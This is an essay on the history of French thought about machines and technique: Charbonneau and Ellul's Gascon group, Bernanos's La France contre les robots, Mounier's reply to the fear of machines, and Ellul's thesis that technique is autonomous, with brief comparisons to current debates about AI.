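Roy has argued since the early 1990s that the Green movement originated with this small Gascon group, and he calls the 1937 essay the birth certificate of political ecology. He also credits the philosopher Quentin Hardy's introduction to the 2014 collection with showing that the Gascons were probably the first recognizable movement for political ecology as a cause of its own, outside left and right. Roy helped to edit that collection, so the two judgments are not fully independent. Chastenet (2021), in *Jacques Ellul et la propagande*, says more cautiously that the group opened the way to political ecology. Laberge also finds the texts pioneering, though he thinks some experts today would consider their attack on progress simplistic.

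Other historians start much earlier. Jarrige (2017), in *Les promesses oubliées de l'écologie politique*, reviews a book by the philosopher Serge Audier, who traces the birth of political ecology to nineteenth-century progressive thinkers who held that nobody could be free in a ruined natural world. Vaillant (2024), in *Of roots and fruit*, discusses Chastenet's own 2023 study of the movement's anarchist roots, which begins with the geographer Élisée Reclus (1830–1905). Reclus, who also came from the Gironde, had connected the defence of nature with that of freedom well before the Gascons did.

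Whether these texts count as political ecology depends partly on the definition. The historian Grégory Quenet, whom *Une histoire politique de l'environnement* quotes, defines political ecology as any current of thought that treats the environment as a material condition of political and economic life, with limits of its own. The 1935 manifesto hardly qualifies, because the limits it sets are on human wants, and Roy himself says that nature was not much of an issue for Ellul at first. The 1937 essay comes closer, since Charbonneau makes contact with nature a condition of freedom.

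Roy is most convincing when he claims only that the Gascons were early in treating ecology as a separate revolutionary cause. His claim about the origins of the Green movement needs evidence of influence, and an essay in a tiny regional newsletter cannot have had much. Charbonneau seems to have agreed. After Ellul's death, he wrote that the movement might have taken root in Bordeaux before California if the two of them had been able to devote themselves to it, and that they had failed as all forerunners do.

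## The robotized human: Bernanos's La France contre les robots

Bernanos reached a diagnosis similar to that of Charbonneau and Ellul, but he wrote much more vehemently and for the whole country, whereas they had written for a few dozen friends. In *La France contre les robots* he calls the industrial machine a robot, but the robots he fears most are people who do as they are told, feel no responsibility for the result, and want only what a machine can give them.

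### A book from Brazil

Bernanos left France in 1938 and spent the war in Brazil, writing against Vichy. The film scholar Nicole Brenez, in a text on the film site Sabzian, dates *La France contre les robots* to 5 January 1945. *Bernanos over de teleurgang der Westerse cultuur*, an early Dutch-language review, says that he wrote it at the end of 1944, which fits. A Free French imprint published the book in 1946, with the copyright in the name of the Free French committee in Brazil. Robert Laffont published the Paris edition in 1947, the year most people now give.

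Several writers have drawn wrong conclusions from that year. *Georges Bernanos and Pope Leo XIV Against the Robots* (2025), from the American Catholic media organization Word on Fire, dates the writing of the book to 1947, after Bernanos's return to France. An English obituary notice, *Georges Bernanos*, had already given the same impression. The publisher of the 2015 edition by Bernanos and Basse announced the book as posthumous, though Bernanos lived until 1948.

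Word on Fire lists atomic bombs among the things Bernanos had seen before he wrote *La France contre les robots*, but he finished the book seven months before Hiroshima. The mistake affects how people read the book's argument, which is mostly about what machines do to people who survive them. In a passage that Avarvarei and Dominte (2019) quote at length in an article of the same title, Bernanos tries to imagine the weapons of the next war and describes a tank whose flamethrower reaches two thousand metres instead of fifty. His best-known remarks on the bomb come from lectures he gave after the war.

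### From the tool to the robot

Bernanos begins with the difference between a tool and a machine. In a passage that Word on Fire quotes, he says that until the eighteenth century people had only tools, each "an extension of the human limb". Then came a cotton-weaving machine, which he dates to about 1760 in England and calls "the first Robot". English workmen smashed it, and the weavers of Lyon later smashed similar machines. The ushers at Bernanos's school told this story to make the boys laugh at the simple-hearted enemies of progress, but he no longer found it funny.

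Bernanos thought machines always brought with them an order that people had to fit their lives around. A weaver with a handloom at home can stop when the baby cries and work late to make up for it. In a mill, one engine drives two hundred looms, so she has to be there when it starts and keep up while it runs. She produces far more cloth, but she now fits her day to the engine, and so do her family, the neighbour who minds the baby and the shop that opens when the shift ends.

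Bernanos's history is imprecise. Lancashire crowds broke spinning jennies in the 1760s, some twenty years before the power loom appeared, and Lyon wove silk. The jenny also fits poorly into his distinction between devices that extend the hand and those that impose an order, because a spinner turned it by hand. Most devices probably do some of both.

In his account, the new order rewards profit and speed. He has one very good argument about profit. *La France contre les robots* denies that free enterprise would lead automatically to happiness, because there will always be more to gain from satisfying people's vices than their needs. Needs can be met, since a man can wear only so many coats, but someone can go on selling to his vanity for as long as he lives. When Bernanos turns to speed, he mostly insults the reader. He pictures the "imbecile" who thrills at the thought of coffee in Paris,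 an aperitif in Chandernagore and dinner in San Francisco, and he asks where all these people are going. He says that thirty, sixty or a hundred million dead would not cure them of wanting to get there faster. He thinks they are running away from themselves, as if enough speed could get them out of their own skins.

Bernanos's central argument in *La France contre les robots* is that the danger lies in the growing number of people who have learned from childhood to want only what machines can give. Nobody has to force them, because a ruler who controls the machines can grant their every wish.

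Bernanos finally connects these people to mass crime. He writes that "obedience and irresponsibility" are the two magic words that will open the paradise of the civilization of machines. Each supports the other, because someone who obeys can tell himself that the decision was not his, and someone who feels no responsibility has no reason to disobey. According to the Dutch-language reviewer, Bernanos blamed the war on the docility of people who no longer wished to think for themselves, or no longer could, rather than on Hitler or fascism.

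A reviewer of the 1950 English translation, *Tradition of Freedom*, noticed a paradox in its closing pages: as war became more horrible, the man who waged it became more respectable. The reviewer had atomic war in mind, but the bombing of German and Japanese cities also illustrates the point. A medieval soldier who killed forty villagers did so at close range and went home with blood on his clothes. A bomb-aimer in 1944 pressed a switch at six thousand metres, over a target that other men had chosen from photographs, and was back at base by morning. He might be a gentle man who would have been sick at the sight of a single body. Yet what they had done haunted some airmen for the rest of their lives, so distance evidently makes responsibility easier to avoid without removing it.

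### Fingerprints

In *France Against the Robots*, Bernanos describes a respectable citizen who does not want to give his fingerprints. Officials ask him what he has to lose, since only a criminal gains by hiding. He sees the force of this argument but is not convinced, and Bernanos takes his side. The methods of Alphonse Bertillon, who had organized the identification of suspects for the Paris police, at first threatened only criminals. Bernanos remarks ironically that this was still true, because "criminal" had come to include any citizen who displeased the regime, the party or its leader.

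This argument is much better reasoned than the insults about speed. Whether a record is harmless depends on who will read it later and why, which the person giving the information cannot know. Bernanos had a recent example in Vichy, which made an identity card compulsory in 1940 and in December 1942 ordered officials to stamp "Juif" on the papers of Jews. Anyone who had filled in the earlier forms honestly could not take the answers back.

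Bernanos's second argument is about habit. People once thought it obvious that an innocent man could conceal his identity if he liked, even for pleasure, and he says the idea no longer occurs to anyone. He expected that people would soon find it natural to leave the key in the lock so that the police could come in at night. If the state found it convenient to brand everyone on the cheek or the buttocks, like cattle, he saw no reason why they would hesitate to submit. After Hiroshima he imagined a new pretext for police searches. New Oxford Review's *Are We Living in Georges Bernanos's Utilitarian Nightmare?* quotes a lecture in which he predicts that nobody will be able to cross a street without twice taking off his trousers so that a policeman can check that he is not hiding a milligram of the precious stuff.

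The French police still need legal grounds to enter a home, and nobody has branded the population, so Bernanos's forecasts on both points were poor. He was right about the smaller matter of anonymity. Few people now would defend a stranger's right to go unidentified simply because the stranger enjoys it.

Fingerprinting doesn't require a machine, only ink, card and a clerk. The Dutch-language reviewer mentions two more of Bernanos's complaints against democratic states, identity cards and conscription, which aren't machines either. Bernanos's best evidence therefore concerns administration, which his contrast between tools and machines does not cover. He came close to Ellul's later and broader idea of technique when he wrote that progress was no longer in man but in methods for using "human material" more efficiently every day.

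### A conspiracy without conspirators

In his most famous sentence, Bernanos says that nobody can understand modern civilization without first admitting that it is "a universal conspiracy" against every kind of inner life. He did not believe that anyone had plotted this conspiracy. In another passage that Avarvarei and Dominte quote, he says that the civilization of machines follows no ideological plan, at least not directly, in its struggle against the inner life, and that it only defends its own principle that action comes first. His position is thus close to that of the 1935 manifesto.

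Bernanos uses "inner life" to mean people's contact with their own souls. He fears that a man can keep his soul without ever feeling it or being at all inconvenienced by it, and he says that one sees this every day. He does not claim that propaganda can remove the soul itself. In a society that values action above everything, someone who sits still and examines his conscience begins to look odd and may eventually look ill.

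Readers who do not believe in souls can still follow most of this. A clerk needs time, even if only ten minutes, to ask himself whether an order is right before he can refuse it. Bernanos links this kind of reflection to freedom when he tells the "imbeciles" he addresses that freedom exists only inside them. A regime could leave every legal liberty in place without losing any control if its citizens no longer did the kind of thinking that leads people to use those liberties.

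Bernanos gives no way of telling how much inner life a person has. No opinion survey could count against him, because he can treat reports of misery as proof that he is right and, if people say they are content with their cars and radios, reply that machines have taught them to be.

### Did the machines do it?

In La France contre les robots, Bernanos states that machines are creating a type of man. His history supports only the weaker claim that machines and mass obedience both spread between about 1760 and 1945. The state also grew over that period, and its growth might explain the obedience on its own. France introduced mass conscription in 1793, when it had hardly any factories.

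Bernanos had seen obedient killing with little machinery. In Majorca in 1936 he lived among people who took neighbours from their villages and shot them, killings he described in *Les Grands Cimetières sous la lune*. The killers needed lists, lorries and rifles, but not a population raised on assembly lines. Factory workers also rebelled, though they should have been among the last in France to do so if machines made people docile. In June 1936 they occupied the Renault and Citroën factories, and strikes spread through much of French industry.

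After the war Bernanos gave a different account of the cause. In the lecture extract *Why We Live in a World of Machines*, he says that mechanization answers modern man's secret wish to be rid of himself, "a desire to resign and renounce", and that machines multiply in proportion to this wish. He also blames greed, saying that speculators who put science to work, rather than science itself, drove mechanical progress to the point of absurdity.

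Bernanos names machines, the wish to renounce and greed as causes but never settles how much each contributed. They could form a loop in which people who are tired of deciding buy a device that decides for them, a company profits and builds a better one, and the buyers' children never learn to decide at all. Bernanos describes this by saying that the snail is in his shell but the shell is also the snail. Such a loop is plausible and would explain how he could blame both people and machines without contradicting himself. Showing that it exists would require comparing similar people with more and fewer machines, or following the same people over time, and Bernanos, who was writing a polemic, did neither.

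The loop also explains why he insists that machines are not the danger. If they were, he says, we would have to dream of destroying them by force, like the iconoclasts who thought that by smashing images they could abolish the beliefs behind them. Avarvarei and Dominte go too far when they conclude that he accepts and supports technological progress. He also wrote that a world won for technique is lost for freedom, and in the later lecture he wondered whether the instinct of the Lyon weavers had really been so wrong. His comparison with the iconoclasts shows only that he thought smashing machines would fail, because people would still want what the machines had given them.

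A more modest claim survives these objections, which is that machines make docility more dangerous even if people are no more docile than they were in 1760. In the lectures that New Oxford Review describes, Bernanos said that people could undo by hand the injustices they had done by hand, whereas only machines can undo what machines have done. Machines increase what a given amount of obedience can accomplish, so forty docile men who could empty a village with swords can burn a city with bombers.

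### The appeal to France

La France contre les robots opens by predicting that if tomorrow's world is like yesterday's, France's attitude towards it will be revolutionary. Bernanos thought that French civilization, as the heir of Greece, had worked for centuries to form free men, meaning men fully responsible for their acts, and that France therefore refuses to enter the paradise of the robots. He dated the high point of this tradition to 1789, when all the French, at least for a moment, shared one faith in liberty. This is a surprising choice for a monarchist, and his royalist and antisemitic past makes his appeals to national tradition harder to take at face value.

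The appeal does give Bernanos a standard for explaining his dislike of robots. He can say that they lack responsibility for what they do, a criterion close to Mounier's definition of a person. The appeal also gave him an audience among people who had refused to obey a French government, because he could tell them that their refusal was the truly French thing to do.

It is worth very little as evidence. Bertillon was French, the Universal Exhibition of 1900 that Bernanos mocked took place in Paris, and plenty of French officials had obeyed Vichy. Bernanos could set such facts aside because, as the publisher of the 2015 edition explains, he addressed an "immortal" France and opposed it to a "perishable" one of parties and political deals. Any French person who behaves like a robot then belongs to the perishable France, so their behavior never counts against the immortal one. Aron and Dandieu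 had been more honest on this point when they said that the disease was Europe's own, whereas Bernanos went back to blaming the English and the Americans for worshipping technique. He was also less free of the machine age than he thought, since he compared the forces of the coming French revolt to gases under pressure in a cylinder.

Avarvarei and Dominte apply the national contrast to copyright law. They associate the English-speaking tradition with skill and labour, and the French one with the mark that a personality leaves on a work. On the French view, even a long, polished and useful text would have no author if no person had left a mark on it. This gives one part of Bernanos's contrast a meaning that a court could use.

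### Bernanos in the commentary on AI

*Emmanuel Mounier a Georges Bernanos*, by the philosopher Petr Horák (1992), presents Mounier as a supporter of technical modernism and Bernanos as an opponent. Film-makers, lawyers, Catholics and, on one reading, a politician who favours AI have recently revived interest in Bernanos.

Jean-Marie Straub's ten-minute film *La France contre les robots* (2020) shows a man walking beside Lake Geneva and reciting Bernanos. Both the film and Bernanos's 1945 text predate public chatbots. Brenez interprets the robots as industrial machines, which she says reign in Nazi, fascist, capitalist, democratic and communist regimes alike. Martin Nadeau's *Bernanos contre les robots* (2023) is a six-page article in the journal *Inter*.

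Avarvarei and Dominte explicitly connect Bernanos to AI, as does Word on Fire. Both quote the same sentence by the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Avarvarei and Dominte conclude that Bernanos must have been right, since Elon Musk now warns that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This does not follow, because Bernanos feared that people would be docile, while Good was concerned about a machine that might not be. The kind of disaster Good had in mind could happen even if citizens were thoughtful and disobedient, and Bernanos's paradise could arrive even if machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

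Word on Fire makes a stronger case when it compares Bernanos to Pope Leo XIV, who told a Chilean cardinal that he chose his name partly because of artificial intelligence, robotics and changing human relationships. Both men ask what a technical revolution does to people. But most of the piece is quotation, and it does not explain which AI systems weaken the inner life or how.

Jean-Philippe Delsol's *Les Robots, le Pape, l'IA et nous* (2026) enthusiastically reviews a short book published in 2026 by David Lisnard, a liberal politician, and Romain Marsily. They say that the real danger is less a machine that thinks like a man than a man who gives up thinking because the machine does it for him. This closely resembles Bernanos's denial that machines are the danger, but none of the lines Delsol quotes mentions Bernanos, and the idea is common enough that they could have reached it independently.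 According to Delsol, Lisnard and Marsily's proposals agree with those of Leo XIV.

Lisnard and Marsily draw the opposite practical conclusion. They regard AI as another technological revolution, like writing, printing and the internet, and think it can save lives, free people's time and deepen their knowledge. They trust families and schools to teach children critical thinking, and they do not want the state to use AI to manage its citizens. Bernanos would have agreed about the state. He would have been less hopeful about schools, because he thought that machines shape what children want from the start, and that companies earn more from people's vices than from their needs. A teacher with a few hours a week would be competing with a product designed to be easier than thinking. Neither book answers the factual question of whether the teacher can succeed.

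Their main example of good AI fits Bernanos's views better than one might expect. They describe a meeting with Jean-Louis Constanza of Wandercraft, a French company that makes robotic exoskeletons for people who cannot walk. The exoskeleton contains far more machinery than any loom of 1760, but the wearer decides where to go. It is a tool by Bernanos's own definition because it extends a human limb.

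## Mounier's case against the fear of machines

Mounier shared Bernanos's faith and his concern for the person, but he thought that Bernanos and most other critics of machines were wrong and were reacting out of fear. He argued this in three lectures between 1946 and 1948, at Unesco, in Geneva and at a week of sociology in Paris. He published them in 1948 as *La petite peur du XXe siècle* (reprinted in 1959). The title seems to play on the Great Fear, the panic that spread through the French countryside in the summer of 1789. The American edition, *Be not afraid* (1962), is subtitled "a denunciation of despair".

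Mounier reasons roughly as follows. Human beings are by nature makers of artificial things, so machines do not separate them from their nature. Christianity values matter and history, so Christians have no special reason to fear machines. The harms that people blame on machines come mostly from the machines' immaturity and from the social order that first used them. Since the evidence therefore does not explain why anyone condemns machines as such, Mounier attributes the condemnation to instinct and to the anxiety of a class that is losing its social position.

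### After Hiroshima

The opening lecture pairs a verse from Revelation with a 1946 newspaper report of an atomic explosion. In the verse, a burning mountain falls into the sea and kills a third of the creatures in it. The report describes similar destruction on a smaller scale. Mounier took the connection seriously. He said humanity had acquired the power to end itself and would now need a heroic effort not to use it.

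Mounier objected to the despair in modern fears of catastrophe. He wrote that Christians who expected the world to end around the year 1000 arranged truces and built churches to prepare a worthy place for God's arrival. He admitted that nearly all historians of his day considered this story a legend, but relied on a recent Sorbonne thesis to dispute their view. He thought modern Europeans faced a similar prospect without hope because they had lost both Christianity and the faith in reason that had replaced it for many.

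Mounier compares people who fear machines to a passenger who despairs of the whole day when his car breaks down. The driver then opens the bonnet and tightens a bolt. Mounier soon decides that this comparison is too comfortable, and that the European is more like a passenger who doesn't know how to drive, in a car at full speed whose driver has just died. He is honest to correct himself, but the correction weakens his charge that the fear is childish, since the second passenger has good reason to be afraid.

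Here he also introduces his premise that artifice could almost be called man's nature. It was not natural for man to fly, he says, but man has flown and is no less human for it. This answers the complaint that machines are bad because they are unnatural, but it does not show whether a particular machine is good for people, because a school and a prison are equally artificial.

Mounier's last complaint is that people use talk of the apocalypse as an alibi. He thought Europe's troubles were many but "precise and localizable", and that people found it easier to consult prophecies than to deal with those troubles. He repeats a story that Clemenceau, when the First World War was going badly, told his press office to put Landru, who had murdered a string of women, in the news. The story cannot be right as he tells it, because the police arrested Landru in April 1919, after the armistice.

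### The machine on trial

In June 1947 Mounier told the sociologists that he had no surveys to show them and more questions than answers. Some of the evidence he did offer was poor. For example, he repeated colonists' claims that Black Africans were strangely inept at turning movements as if these claims were observations.

Mounier's named opponents include the Victorian writers Thomas Carlyle and John Ruskin, the Italian author Gina Lombroso, Duhamel and, above all, Bernanos. In the lecture on progress he adds three contemporaries: the esoteric writer René Guénon, the Catholic traditionalist Gustave Thibon and, more gently, the philosopher Gabriel Marcel. He also mocks the scouts' escape into nature and the wish for a world on a human scale, a phrase he admits he once used, and he regrets the harsh antimodernism of some young Protestant followers of the theologian Karl Barth. He does not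 name Charbonneau or Ellul, his former allies in Bordeaux, but they could have recognized themselves in any of these remarks, whether or not he had them in mind.

Mounier thinks these critics mean to criticize the essence of the machine, but that most of their criticisms apply to capitalism. Bernanos, for example, writes of making people disgusted with machines, "that is to say" with a life directed entirely towards output, efficiency and profit. Mounier italicizes "that is to say" because such a life and a machine are different things. He argues that low wages and dismal suburbs came from how owners used the first machines.

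Mounier attributed other harms to haste. He compared humanity to a pedestrian who hears a car horn behind him and jumps about, putting himself in danger, before he collects himself and steps aside. He thought humanity had not yet collected itself. Machines had concentrated people in cities and might later disperse them. He even expected mechanization to level off as people got as many conveniences as they wanted and basic inventions reached their best form, as he said the telephone already had.

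Mounier finds the case against machines weak and looks for other reasons for its popularity. He points to centuries of contempt for manual work, from Cicero to the French secondary school, which taught the sons of the middle class never to touch a tool. He also cites the long association of machines with war, and a longing for Mother Nature that he treats as a wish to return to the womb. He says that fear of the machine as a social myth was bourgeois, because a worker knows the machine and it cannot lower his standing, while a bank clerk or a teacher does not know it and has a position to lose. In the lecture on progress, he says that some Christians had tied themselves to the bourgeoisie and now shared the despair of a declining class.

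In her essay on right-wing thought, published in Spanish as *El pensamiento político de la derecha*, Simone de Beauvoir borrows Mounier's term "little fear" to describe the dread with which conservatives of the 1950s spoke of the end of civilization.

### What Mounier conceded

The encyclopedia article *French Perspectives* describes the book as an "unconditional justification of technology" in response to Hiroshima, and places Mounier among the many French thinkers who adopted the Marxist view that machines as such pose no problem. The first half of the lecture to the sociologists supports this reading, but the second half contradicts it.

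Mounier says that the fear of machines is a response to real and sometimes massive dangers. Marx had blamed capitalism alone for turning people into things, but Mounier calls it a gratuitous assumption that capitalism was the only cause. The same effects had appeared under very different regimes, so technique seemed to carry a hubris of its own. He recalls that Henry Ford, when someone asked why he kept starting new businesses, replied that he could not stop.

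Mounier thinks the danger lies in abstraction. People learn to ignore what they cannot measure in mechanics, use in industry or price in trade, and they end by denying that it exists. Machines also put distance between a decision and its effect. A villager knows his neighbour, but the head of the French social security system has millions of neighbours and sees none of them. Few people could kill a man who was looking at them, whereas an official can cross out a name in red pencil and leave the rest to an apparatus. Mounier concludes that "the machine for saving humanity is first of all a machine for forgetting men." He extends the word "machine" to mechanisms whose cogs are men and files, an idea very close to what Ellul would call technique seven years later.

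Mounier then looks for counterweights. Like Bloch, he thinks that radio can train the ear of a vast public. He also points out that law, language and the Church, like machines, stand between people and can become rigid, and that someone who refused everything of this kind would have to live like a mollusc on a rock. These are good points. He also claims that efficiency restrains itself, since even an inhumane technocrat will hesitate to start a war that brings no gain. This is less convincing, because it presumably gives the technocrat no reason to avoid a war that would bring gains.

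### Christianity and progress

Mounier also tells Christians who think their faith requires them to distrust progress that the idea of progress came largely from that faith. Many Greeks believed that time ran in circles. The Stoic Chrysippus taught that the same people would live again in the next cycle, perhaps with small differences. Jews and Christians gave history a direction, and for Christians it centered on one event that would never recur. Genesis also puts Adam to work in the garden before the Fall, so work cannot have begun as a punishment.

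Mounier therefore rejects the common view that technique is neutral. He thinks it has a part in humanity's liberation and can do great harm for that very reason. Borrowing St Paul's description of the body, he says the whole world of machines is at least meant to be a temple of the Holy Spirit. He also quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who argued that mysticism calls for mechanics because people who fear hunger have little attention left for God.

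Mounier called his position "tragic optimism". He believed that history progresses in the end, but unevenly and with permanent losses. He was already inclined toward this view long before Hiroshima. In a 1935 review of the Swiss Protestant writer Denis de Rougemont, he worried about a pessimism that was "too tense and inhuman", and ended by asking Rougemont not to forget tenderness.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Christians must despise matter, but it shows little else, because a believer may hold that matter is good and still think that a given factory ruins the people in it. Mounier also finds it deeply significant that technical civilization and Christianity cover the same area. He makes too much of this overlap, since Japan had industrialized without becoming Christian, and Ethiopia had been Christian since the fourth century without industrializing.

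### Does explaining a fear refute it?

Suppose a man refuses to walk past a farm because a dog bit him when he was six. His neighbours can explain his fear completely without knowing anything about the farm's dog. That explanation gives them a reason not to treat his fear as evidence, but they still have to look at the dog to find out whether it bites.

Mounier's psychological explanation is limited in the same way. If he is right, the dread of machines among many educated people is very weak evidence that machines are dangerous, because they would feel it even if machines were harmless. But their reasons may still be good, and Mounier found that some were when he examined what machines do.

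Mounier's claim about class is also doubtful. He knew that workers had smashed machines more than once, but he sets these cases aside as plain self-defence against unemployment, fines and factory discipline, with no myth behind them. That may be true of the machine-breakers, but it means that under his theory a worker's hostility never counts as the fear in question, while a teacher's always does. The sociologists could have tested the idea by asking workers and clerks the same questions, as he invited them to.

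The method can also be used against Mounier. According to *Bernanos over de teleurgang der Westerse cultuur*, Bernanos's "imbeciles" included intellectual technicians who had submitted for the sake of money and power. In 1948, engineers and planners were rising in France while the old bourgeoisie was declining, so class could explain the love of machines as easily as the fear of them. Mounier's admirers had motives too. A British reviewer of *Be Not Afraid* wrote that the portrait of Mounier at the front, with its rough, boyish eagerness, was reason enough not to be afraid.

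### What Bernanos and Ellul could answer

Mounier hoped that demand would level off, but Bernanos, who died the year the book came out, had already argued that vanity, unlike need, has no limit. The history of the telephone suggests that Bernanos was right. Mounier considered the device finished, but manufacturers have since added a camera, shopping and films.

Bernanos could also reject the story of the pedestrian, because the man who steps out of the way of the car still wants what he wanted before. Bernanos feared that people would adapt to machines by coming to want only what machines provide, and successful adaptation of that kind would be the harm he had warned of.

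Ellul's best reply is that people do not have time for the long apprenticeship Mounier counted on. Mounier remarked that life had taken hundreds of thousands of years to settle into its order, while man the machine-maker was only two centuries old. But according to the opening passage of Vandenbroeck's *Société technicienne*, a comparison of Ellul with the theologian Paul Tillich, urgent problems force people to use each new method as soon as they find it, before anyone can measure its effects.

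Ellul could add that Mounier had left nobody able to bring machines under control. If capitalism misused the first machines, a better social order would need a state strong enough to use them well. But Ellul wrote, in a line quoted in *Beyond Ellul's Technique* (Roy, 2024), that the state and technique strengthen each other. Mounier had partly admitted this when he found the same hubris under every regime. He could still reply that this tendency, though strong, is not inevitable, and that people have reformed states and churches before.

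### Mounier's reasoning and AI

Mounier knew of the first computers. He mentions machines that could carry out calculations too long for a human lifetime, and welcomes them as a case of technique solving a problem it had created. He also knew the idea of a machine takeover from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer warns that people are building their own successors and will end as parasites on them, like aphids. Mounier summarizes this warning at some length, then drops it with the words "But let us leave the myth," without arguing that it could not happen.

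Someone could use Mounier's general method to argue against both fears in the present debate, by saying that translators and teachers denounce AI because it threatens their standing, and that forecasters of takeover have revived an old apocalypse. The class explanation fits the second group badly, though, since some of those who warn of takeover build the systems. Mounier had met this difficulty with the atomic bomb, where neither ignorance of the machine nor a declining class could explain the fear among its makers. He quotes one of them, the chemist Harold Urey, who said that he was frightened and that every scientist he knew was frightened too.

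The argument from immaturity separates the two fears more sharply, because it assumes that people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. If AI makes people dependent or careless, they may notice, and schools and laws may slowly correct the problem, though Mounier warned that the bad period could last a very long time. A takeover of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would leave nobody to learn from it, and Mounier had accepted that humanity could make a mistake of that sort with the bomb.

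Mounier's story about Landru resembles Bender and Hanna's complaint that takeover talk is a distraction. But Landru was a murderer whom the police had to catch, so something can be a distraction and also a real danger. Mounier's demand for precise and localizable troubles is more useful. A claimant's complaint that they can no longer reach anyone at the benefits office easily meets it. The claim that "AI is destroying the human" does not, and a takeover forecast does so only if the forecaster can explain, step by step, how people would lose control.

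## The autonomy of technique: Ellul's argument and the objections to it

Mounier believed that people could regain control of their machines. In the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul says that Mounier and Bergson hoped to master technical means with an extra quantity of soul, and accuses both of ignorance and incurable idealism. Ellul thought this hope was empty because technique had become autonomous. He argued for that claim in the book's second chapter and applied it to the economy, the state and human beings in the next three.

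### Seven characteristics

Ellul distinguishes the technical operation from the technical phenomenon to show what is modern about technique in his broad sense. A potter who fires his kiln as his father did performs a technical operation, because he uses a method that works. The technical phenomenon begins when someone compares kilns, measures the fuel each pot takes and deliberately looks for the best method. People have always performed technical operations, but Ellul thought that they had looked for the one best way in every field at once only in the last two or three centuries.

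Ellul listed seven characteristics of modern technique, and thought two of them, rationality and artificiality, too obvious to need much discussion. Rationality means that calculation replaces habit and spontaneity, as when a dairy farmer who used to judge her cows by eye starts weighing their milk and keeping a record of each animal. Artificiality means that people replace a natural setting with one they have made. For example, the farmer moves her cows from the meadow to a shed with measured feed and electric light.

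Ellul built his argument on automatism, self-augmentation, unity, universality and autonomy, and the same farm can show how they fit together.

Automatism of choice means that efficiency determines which method people use. Once people have measured that one method yields more than another, they no longer feel that they are choosing. Ellul compared this to deciding whether four is greater than three. For example, a milking machine lets a farmer milk several times as many cows in an hour, and the dairy soon pays a price that suits farmers who own one. A farmer without a machine is free to go on milking by hand, but she will probably have sold her farm within ten years.

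Self-augmentation means that new techniques grow out of existing ones, through small improvements by people who mostly never meet. Ellul's example is textile machinery. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom used up the surplus. Similarly, the milking machine gives the farmer more milk than she can keep cool, so she needs a refrigerated tank, a road that a tanker can use, a loan to pay for it all, and a vet for the diseases that spread in a crowded shed. Ellul added two laws, that technical progress is irreversible within a civilization and that it grows geometrically. The second is hard to test because there is no unit for measuring technique.

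Unity, which the English translation calls "monism", means that the parts of technique interlock, so nobody can keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. Ellul rejected the claim that technique is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. In his view, running over a neighbour is a crime, not a use of cars, and the normal use of cars already includes traffic jams and ordinary accidents. The police were his harsher example. To be sure of catching every criminal, they would have to watch everybody, so good detection and general surveillance rely on the same files. On the farm, the refrigerated tank leads to both cheap milk and the closure of small dairies, so a minister cannot get the cheap milk without the closures.

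Universality means that technique spreads to every country and every activity. If the farmer leaves farming for a job in insurance, she will have to work with targets and record cards there too.

Morals and politics adapt last. Officials write hygiene rules with refrigerated tanks in mind. The agricultural college teaches students to raise yields, and the neighbours come to judge a farmer by how much milk his cows give. By the time parliament debates the disappearance of small farms, the roads have been built, the herds bought and the debts taken on, and members mostly discuss compensation. Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought this order, with technique first and judgment afterwards, had become normal.

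### What "autonomous" claims

Going by its Greek roots, "autonomous" means having its own law. Ellul's thesis that technique is autonomous combines a claim about causes with a claim about standards. He says new techniques arise mainly from existing techniques and people's search for efficiency, and much less from moral, political or economic aims. He also says that people who work in a technical field accept no judgment on their methods from outside it. He held this view all his life, and more than twenty years after first stating it, he gave autonomy, self-augmentation and automatism a chapter each in *The Technological System*.

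Ellul's argument does not attribute a will to machines. Similarly, English lost most of its case endings between about 1000 and 1400 through ordinary conversation. Nobody planned the change, and no king could have stopped it by decree. A linguist can describe how the language changed without attributing any intention to it. Ellul's American publisher aptly described dehumanization, on the jacket of the 1964 edition, as coming "not by design but by drift".

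Ellul invites the misunderstanding that technique is an agent, because he often makes it the subject of active verbs. In the last chapter, he writes that technology "cannot put up with intuitions" and must dress itself in mathematics. A reader can restate this in terms of what people do. An official turns down a proposal because its author has no figures, and the next applicant brings figures. The argument loses nothing when restated, and a claim about "technique" that nobody could restate in this way would deserve suspicion.

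When engineers call an AI agent autonomous, they mean that it acts without step-by-step instructions. But technique could be autonomous in Ellul's sense even if every machine obeyed its owner perfectly.

### Determinism

Critics usually call Ellul a technological determinist, someone who thinks that technology determines the shape of society. The label leaves out his further belief that, in modern societies, political decisions about technology mostly ratify what technical conditions have already settled. A historian could accept the first claim without the second, holding that railways remade France but that French politicians decided whether and where to build them.

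Ellul's argument that technique is autonomous looks like fatalism. He opens the last chapter by calling it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". If that is literally true, writing a long book of warning seems pointless. It would also leave little room for the free and responsible person Ellul had set out to defend in the 1930s.

Ellul answered in the foreword to the American edition that he was describing what would probably happen, as a physician describes the likely course of a disease. He named three events that would prove him wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat to their inner lives and decided to assert their freedom. He also thought that people are born unfree and become free by recognizing what determines them and overcoming it. For him, resisting necessity therefore required an honest account of it.

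Ellul's answer in his foreword avoids fatalism but weakens his argument. It replaces the claim that nobody can guide technique, which his last chapter depends on, with the claim that people probably will not guide it unless enough of them decide to. Mounier could have agreed with the second claim, since a population that wakes up and asserts its freedom does not look very different from one that has acquired more soul. The two men still disagreed about how likely this was.

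### Who decides what is efficient?

Automatism of choice is probably the weakest step in the argument. Efficiency is a ratio between something people want and something they use up, so "the most efficient method" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what belongs on each side. The big shed is more efficient if the farmer counts milk per hour of work. If she counts milk per litre of diesel, or the number of families that a valley can support, the meadow may be.

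Historians and sociologists who study the social shaping of technology have collected cases of this kind. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the best known in 1984. Victorian cyclists disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and rather dangerous, while other people saw only the danger of falling off. Makers tried many designs over some twenty years before the low bicycle with equal wheels became standard. They first offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration, but the tyres also helped cyclists win races. Nobody in 1880 could have calculated that the low bicycle was the "one best way" it now appears to be.

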